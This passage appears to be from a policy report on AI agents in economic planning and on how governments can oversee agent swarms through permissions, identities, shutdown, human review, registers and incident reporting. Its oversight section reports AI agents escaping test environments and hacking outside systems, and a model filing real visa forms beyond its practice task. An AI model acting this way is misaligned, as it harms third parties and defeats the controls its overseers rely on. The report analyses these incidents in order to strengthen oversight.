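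Agents could help more cheaply by checking reports. They could compare plant A's claims with its electricity meters, its invoices and similar plants abroad. If a plant caught lying loses its surplus and pays a fine of 5,000, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught reaches about 17%. Checking reports is probably the most useful thing agents could do for a planner. But plant A would have agents too, and they could produce very plausible fake invoices.

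A planner's aims can do more harm than false reports. Acemoglu (2023) gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, when Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could.

### Simulated taxpayers and trading agents

A government that could test policies on simulated people might avoid some mistakes without controlling anyone's production. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with income tax. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played up to 100 workers, each with a short biography and an earning power drawn from US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose how many hours a week to work, from 0 to 100. Another copy of the model acted as the tax planner. It set rates for seven income brackets, gave the workers 128 steps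 to adjust, then used the results to choose new rates. The simulation divided all the revenue equally among the workers.

The language-model planner's final tax rates scored 93% higher on social welfare than the actual US federal rates of 2024. An ordinary numerical search that started from the planner's rates increased that gain to 114%. In a simpler version with three tax brackets and purely rational workers, a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez also beat the planner.

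The 93% is not an estimate of what the United States would gain. The score divides each worker's well-being by their income, so someone who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as someone who earns $200,000. Workers also lost a lot of well-being whenever the model classified their invented character as dissatisfied with the tax, so some of the gain may come from avoiding this penalty. The workers could respond to the tax only by changing their hours, while real entrepreneurs can also hire an accountant to lower their taxes or move to a state with lower taxes.

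In *LLM Economist*, Karten and colleagues set the spread of incomes to match the census, but they did not compare the simulated workers' reactions with those of real taxpayers. The best-known direct comparison of simulated and real people is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), for which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulated people reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They did less well at predicting the participants' choices in economic games, which are closer to what a tax ministry needs to know. The two-hour interviews also contain far more information about each person than the brief biographies that Karten and colleagues used.

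*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports experiments in which language models behaved much like the consistent, utility-maximising individuals of economic theory. If that finding holds, the models may be too consistent to stand in for the public.

Agents can also trade on people's behalf, which would strengthen markets if they did it well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. Customers gained only if an order included everything they had asked for, and they gained more if the price was low. When the customers' agents received the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

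When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. In such a market, prices would no longer work as Hayek described, because a seller would gain more from a fast reply than from a low price. The platform could partly fix this by holding all offers for a minute and showing them together. Newer models may also choose more carefully.

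*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares planning and markets directly in simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, though it doesn't use language models. It scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption. The planner had the lowest loss in all five economies held back for testing, averaging 0.110, against 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for a market with extra ways to smooth out shocks.

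Fernández Salguero then explains why this does not show that planning is better. The planner knows exactly how much steel or power each sector needs from the others, which is much of what Hayek said nobody could know. In one typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them. The program also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights. In its test of false reports, lying brought no benefit, but the planner had an independent signal of each true need and everybody exaggerated at once. Plant A, by contrast, is the only one lying, and the planner has nothing but its report to go on.

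### What China is doing

China has a powerful state, plenty of data and a long history of economic plans, so it is the obvious place to look for planning by agents. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council (2025), published a programme called AI Plus. The programme's targets are a penetration rate for "smart terminals" and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Smart terminals include phones, cars and household devices, so the country could come close to the first target with new phones and very few agents.

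Little of AI Plus is central planning in Mises's sense. It encourages companies to use AI in design, production and services, and calls for better matching of supply and demand along supply chains, but it does not assign output to factories. Later documents apply the programme to particular fields. The manufacturing document, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets out plans to select 1,000 model enterprises, and the Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) covers schools. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy* compares AI Plus with Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that it explains through the example of food delivery. Private companies such as Meituan connected restaurants, riders and customers without a ministry planning the meals.

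China's current five-year plan, the fifteenth, covers 2026 to 2030. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party called for AI Plus to reach every industry. Since 2006, these plans have had two kinds of targets. Officials must answer for binding targets, on matters such as emissions, while the government only expects the economy to meet the others. Unlike Soviet plans, these plans leave most decisions to firms, but cheap state credit and pressure from local officials can make firms feel somewhat bound by the non-binding targets.

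The national computing network comes closer to real planning. Under a scheme called East-West Compute Transfer, China builds data centres in its western regions, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Under AI Plus, the centres are meant to work as one network, with data, compute and electricity coordinated across the country. If power cost 4 US cents less per kilowatt-hour in the west, a data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would save about $35 million.

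Compute is unusually well suited to planning because operators can measure it precisely and move a job a thousand kilometres in milliseconds. But the network's managers still have to decide whose job runs first. If compute is free, every ministry will call its job urgent, much as plant A exaggerates its costs. Charging for each hour of chip time would reveal which jobs users value most, so even a state network would probably work better with prices.

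### Forecasts and faster offices

A state can gain from agents without central planning if they improve its forecasts. Suppose customers want 90 units but a forecast says 99. The two plants, both honest, make 66 and 33. Production costs 3,267, or 21% more than necessary, and nine units go to waste. In this example, a 10% forecasting error does more damage than plant A's lie. Better forecasts of medicine demand or electricity use could bring large benefits, and a government that publishes them helps private firms as much as its own planners.

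Economic forecasts are harder than weather forecasts because people react to them. If a ministry announces a coming shortage of antibiotics, hospitals may stock up and cause the shortage sooner. Even a good forecast of demand for existing products would not have shown that people would want a new one, such as the Walkman.

Faster administration is the more certain gain. Efforts toward it include the United Arab Emirates' target for agents in half of government services and China's plans for AI in paperwork and public tenders. A company that gets its permit in a week can act on what it knows before the opportunity passes. Agents in government offices may therefore do more for Hayek's man on the spot than for a central planner.

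### A fair test

Nobody seems to have tried central planning by agents in a real economy, so there is no field evidence that it would give a state an advantage. A government could test it on one kind of good, such as common medicines. In randomly chosen districts, agents would assign orders to factories. In the other districts, factories would bid for orders with the help of equally good agents. Independent auditors would then check the true costs.

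If costs typically vary by 15% between districts, reliably detecting a 5% difference would take about 144 districts in each group. China has more than 2,800 counties, which is more than enough for such a trial. The trial should last several years, because factories need time to learn what to hide, and it should include at least one new drug and one supplier that suddenly fails. If the planned districts were still cheaper at the end, without more shortages, the result would weaken Hayek's case against central planning. However, medicines are standard products, so planning fashion or software could still be much harder.

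The argument about the Walkman needs a different test. Each January, agents could predict the sales of products that companies are about to launch. A year later, researchers could check whether the agents' predictions or the companies' own were closer to actual sales. A planner should not replace the companies unless its predictions are more accurate than theirs.

Researchers could test simulated taxpayers on a tax change that took effect after the model's training ended, and compare their responses with real tax returns. They should include changes that people could avoid by shifting income or retiring early, since a model that only adjusts working hours would miss those responses.

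## Can governments oversee agent swarms?

A government that lets agents order medicines, audit taxpayers or issue permits has to limit what they can do, watch them while they work, and find out who is responsible when they cause harm. In 2026 even the leading AI companies struggled to do this. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

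Alan Chan and colleagues argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that agents need shared external systems as well as good training, just as the internet needs secure connections. These systems would tie each action to an agent and to the person or company behind it, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and undo harm.

### Before deployment: permissions and tests

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications. Restricting the model to a short list of permitted websites would probably have prevented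 all 20 submissions, however the model interpreted its task.

The standards agency NIST, the signals intelligence agency NSA, and CISA recommend such a list in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They also advise companies to give agents only the access a task needs, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points.

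Restricting channels also makes a swarm easier to test. If the health ministry's thirty sub-agents can each talk only to the orchestrator, there are 30 links to examine, compared with 465 if they can also message one another.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together. Their framework, which Australia's industry department funded, recommends testing the whole system in a closed environment, starting with a few agents. It also recommends introducing faults deliberately, for example by removing a sub-agent or feeding in contradictory results.

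Tests can't prove much about rare errors, though. Suppose a government runs 1,000 agents that each make ten consequential decisions an hour, or 10,000 in all. After 300 realistic test decisions without a serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an error rate of 1% would still mean 100 serious errors an hour. To be equally confident of no more than one an hour, the government would need about 30,000 test decisions without a serious error, and would have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed the model. A good test result therefore justifies a small first deployment but not a national one.

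### During use: identity, logs and a way to stop

An official can't stop an agent without knowing which one it is. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, its own permissions and a named owner. If thirty sub-agents share one official's account and one of them orders the wrong antibiotic, the order will appear in the log under the official's name, and nobody will know which sub-agent to correct.

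Agents also need to check their permissions at the moment they act. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent last checked its limit several days earlier, when negotiations began, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The company now has to dispute a deal with a seller who did nothing wrong.

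Temporary credentials reduce this risk. If credentials last 24 hours and nobody can cancel them sooner, the 1,000 agents could make 240,000 more decisions after an official withdraws their authority. With ten-minute credentials, they could make about 1,700. But agents on long tasks have to keep renewing short-lived credentials, and a fault in the renewal service would stop the whole swarm.

Stopping an orchestrator may not stop the sub-agents it created. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shutdown order should pass automatically to every sub-agent, and that sub-agents should expire on their own if the order never arrives. Someone on duty must also be willing to give the order. The United Arab Emirates assesses ministers partly on how fast they adopt agents, which gives their staff a reason to hesitate before shutting agents down.

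### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Keeping a "human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each action before the system carries it out. If 1,000 agents each propose ten actions an hour and each decision takes two minutes, reviewers must do 20,000 minutes of work every hour, which takes 334 people. Covering every hour of the week would take about 1,400 reviewers working 40 hours each, more than the number of agents. With only 20 people on duty, each decision would get about seven seconds.

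Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every decision, but it misses some faults. If reviewers check 1% of decisions, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that their sample will contain no instance of a fault that occurs 100 times. They will also overlook some faults in the decisions they do check.

| Share of decisions checked | Reviewers on duty | Chance of missing a fault repeated 100 times | The same, if reviewers notice only 60% of the faults they see |
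|---|---|---|---|
| All | 334 | None | Practically none |
| 3% | 10 | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 4 | 37% | 55% |

A swarm can repeat a fault very quickly. If a mistake in shared instructions affects every decision, the swarm makes 100 bad decisions in 36 seconds. Sampling is quite good at catching this kind of fault, though usually after some damage. It is nearly useless against a single disastrous decision, since checking 1% of decisions misses it 99% of the time.

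The obvious compromise is to review every dangerous decision and sample the rest. If 100 of the 10,000 decisions are hard to reverse and each gets ten minutes, that takes 17 people. Another ten could check 3% of the others. A national service could realistically employ 27 reviewers, but this approach depends on sorting the decisions correctly. If software wrongly classes five dangerous decisions an hour as routine, reviewers will come across one of them about every seven hours.

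Other models can help with checking, but they tend to make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would not have revealed the error in those cases.

At this scale, a human can be in the loop for only a small share of decisions. For the rest, people can set limits, check samples and stop the system, which engineers often call being "on the loop". A law that simply requires human approval would allow seven-second reviews. A better law would set a maximum workload for each reviewer and a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they don't forget how to make them.

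### When agents belong to different organisations

As long as the ministry runs every agent, it can read all the logs and stop the whole system. Reid and colleagues show how this changes once its agents interact with other organisations' agents.

Suppose the ministry's agent buys antibiotics from a drug company's agent, and the delivery arrives a week late. Each side can see only its own records. One agent may have taken "deadline" to mean the date of arrival, and the other the date of dispatch. To settle the dispute, the two organisations need to have agreed beforehand on common definitions, a shared way to identify agents, and logs that each side signs so that neither can alter them later. A delay before deals become binding would give people on both sides a chance to intervene.

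On the open internet, agents may interact with no agreement in place and no way to tell who owns the other agent. One agent may pose as ten enthusiastic customers. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as a possible enemy.

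Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that existing frameworks from the United States, Singapore and the EU are broadly adequate for agents inside one organisation but not for agents that meet online. Ruan bases this on a checklist of 64 functions drawn from Talcott Parsons's sociology, and finds at most 19% of them in the network around OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Agents may not need the same institutions as a human society, but Reid and colleagues find a similar gap using ordinary risk analysis. The technical standards for agent identity are largely ready, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials.

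Even perfect records may not show who or what was at fault, because harm can come from a series of decisions that were each reasonable. An organisation can prepare by deciding in advance which official is accountable for the result, whichever agent contributed most.

### A state register of agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments register agents roughly as they register companies and vehicles. Each entry would name a legally responsible person or organisation and link to a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do. Software would check each important action against that statement beforehand, then allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Cancelling the registration would end the agent's authority.

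The health ministry creates thirty new sub-agents every morning for one report, or almost 11,000 a year. Blycha and colleagues would record each one under its orchestrator, with no more authority than the orchestrator has. The record would remain after the sub-agent was gone, so investigators could still trace what it did.

People who want to do harm will not register their agents, and anyone can run an open-weight model privately. The register could still work if banks, suppliers and government offices refused to deal with unregistered agents, since an agent that can't pay or sign for anything is less useful. This would not stop an agent that breaks into computers. Some laws, particularly those that depend on what is "reasonable", are also hard to turn into a check that software can make in a fraction of a second. Blycha and colleagues say the work still to do includes practical tests and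 a formal analysis of possible attacks.

The government would also learn a lot from the register about how every company works, and whoever controlled the register could switch off an opponent's agents. It seems more sensible to start with a narrower register, covering agents that spend public money, change official records or help to use force. The public has the strongest claim to know who is responsible for those agents.

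### After harm: reports and liability

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will begin requiring reports within 72 hours at the start of 2027. But according to Fischer and Presta, the states define reportable incidents so narrowly that no breakout so far has clearly qualified.

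The EU has a similar problem. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the Act covered the attack, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

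Liability is also unclear, because the main US law against hacking applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and in many of these cases no person intended that. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports a different approach from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours using existing law. He told Congress that people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so liability can depend on whether they took reasonable care. California makes a related argument in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November, which alleges that the company endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

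Chilson's approach looks promising for governments too, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what an agent intended. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a ministry would probably fail with the same argument. Blycha and colleagues discuss strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes even if they were careful. That would be simpler for victims, but small organisations might avoid using agents unless they could buy insurance.

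### The rules in four jurisdictions

The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards for agents. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, works with industry to develop standards for security and identity. Six companies have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

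Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

The EU AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent is subject to the rules for the model it runs on and, if it does something like assess welfare claims, the rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules require logs and human oversight, and public authorities must enter most such uses in an EU database. This database is a limited version of the register that Blycha and colleagues want. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

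China regulates agents partly through rules for other AI services. Since September 2025, it has required hidden labels in AI-generated files to include the name of the company that provided the service. Such a label can link a file to a company, but it doesn't show which agent took an action or on whose authority. An identity standard for agents would have to include both.

| | Whom the rules bind | What they must show | Who enforces them |
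|---|---|---|---|
| **US federal standards** | Nobody | Limited access, monitoring and a way to stop agents, if they choose to follow the advice | Nobody |
| **White House accord** | Its six signatories, morally | Controls and audits | Nobody by law, though the White House can apply pressure |
| **California** | Frontier developers | Reports of critical safety incidents | State attorney general |
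| **Singapore's framework** | Nobody | Limits on risk and accountable people, if they follow it | Nobody, though other laws still apply |
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of general-purpose models, and those who supply or use high-risk systems | Risk assessments and incident reports; logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | The AI Office for models, mostly national authorities for other systems |
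| **China's rules on generative AI** | Companies that offer it to the public | Labels, plus a security assessment and registered algorithm if the service can sway public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |

The EU has the broadest binding rules on paper, but its first real case showed how much depends on how they define an incident. Most of the duties in force also fall on the company that built the model, so a ministry that gives a good model too many permissions may break none of them.

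### The White House task force

The US government's main response to the breakouts is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, is designing a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

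The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it had asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Without a legal duty to report, however, the penalty is unclear.

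In November the Trump AI task force discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks by agents without fear of legal consequences. But the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. The companies understand their systems better than any official, and could update standards in weeks, but they would be judging their own failures. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues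 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require government involvement.

### Does the government have the staff?

Geller noted that CISA, ARI's choice of lead agency for AI, was still missing from public discussion of the task force in November. But CISA has had some part in the work, since it helped write the October practices.

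The agency has also lost about a third of its staff to layoffs and departures under Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress cut it by around $300 million. The proposed budget for 2027 is about $2.49 billion, 13% less than in 2025. In August, CISA dropped six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, which it called redundant. The loss will probably affect small water utilities most. James Lewis, who helped design earlier US cyber policy, described utilities with 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time.

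CISA's acting director says hundreds of new employees will soon join, and The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Both may help, but Lewis, asked whether CISA had reached the point of no longer functioning, answered, "We've reached it." The Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a large role in AI security, has only a few dozen staff and recently lost some of its AI specialists, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

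CISA's staff losses show how little spare capacity there is for oversight. They don't prove that oversight has failed, since nobody has published how well CISA supervised anything before the cuts. Under the mixed arrangement, a single service with 1,000 agents needs 27 reviewers on duty, or about 113 employees to cover the whole week. Fifty such services would need more than 5,600 employees. The ministries would have to supply most of them, and an agency like CISA would check how well they review.

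### When the state oversees itself

Governments have the weakest rules for some of their own most dangerous agents. The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump told US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some earlier provisions he considered barriers, though he also promised responsible use, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

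The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapon systems, so an agent that only drafts a target list may fall outside it. On 5 June the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public sign that it had done so.

They also describe a chain of command for a military swarm. One officer would be accountable for the swarm, no agent would have more authority than the agent that created it, and each agent's authority would end automatically after a set time or outside a set area. The automatic end is useful even without a register, because an agent that has lost contact with headquarters can't receive an order to stop.

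Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) describes a June order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release, and the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models need review. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good, and the government running them is also a customer that wants the models quickly.

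Legislators can demand secret records and refuse to pay for a system. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations when they take control in January. Members of both parties have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, objected that a rule can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology will look entirely different. This is a fair objection to rules about particular designs, but it is much weaker against a duty to report harm or name a responsible official, which would still make sense for agents nobody has built yet.

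However, the hearing was about companies. Committees could ask the army and the intelligence services, in closed session if needed, how many agents they run, what those agents may do without approval, and how often someone has had to stop one. It is also harder for one person to misuse the agents when several institutions know this.

Courts can help only when someone knows enough to sue. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how long a remedy can take, even without military secrecy. From 2015 the government used a crude automated calculation to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. It claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people before it conceded a court case in late 2019. A royal commission reported in 2023. The institutions eventually worked, but Robodebt's victims had letters to show a judge, while someone whom a secret swarm wrongly puts on a watch list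 may never find out.

### What would settle it

Governments can measure most of this fairly cheaply. Supervisors could slip 400 known errors into the normal flow of decisions, without warning and at both busy and quiet times. They could then estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, to within about five percentage points. They could also order a stop at a random moment and count how many decisions the agents make afterwards. To test identity and logs, an outside investigator could pick 100 old decisions and count how many the ministry can match to the responsible official within a day.

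Reporting is harder to test, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. But comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose companies report 40 breakouts in a year, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The companies reported half of the breakouts the researchers found, so they probably reported about half of all breakouts, which puts the total around 80. If some incidents are hard for everyone to detect, the total is higher.

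For secret systems, security-cleared inspectors who answer to the legislature could run the same tests and publish only the scores. If they reported that an intelligence service's reviewers caught 62% of planted errors, for example, the service's enemies would learn very little.

Good scores would still not prove that review prevents harm. To test this, a government could randomly assign tax offices to different levels of review, such as 1% of decisions, 3%, or only the dangerous ones. A year later, independent auditors would count the mistakes that reached taxpayers in a sample of decisions from every office. If the offices with more reviewers did no better, the government should move the extra reviewers to setting permissions and testing the agents before use.
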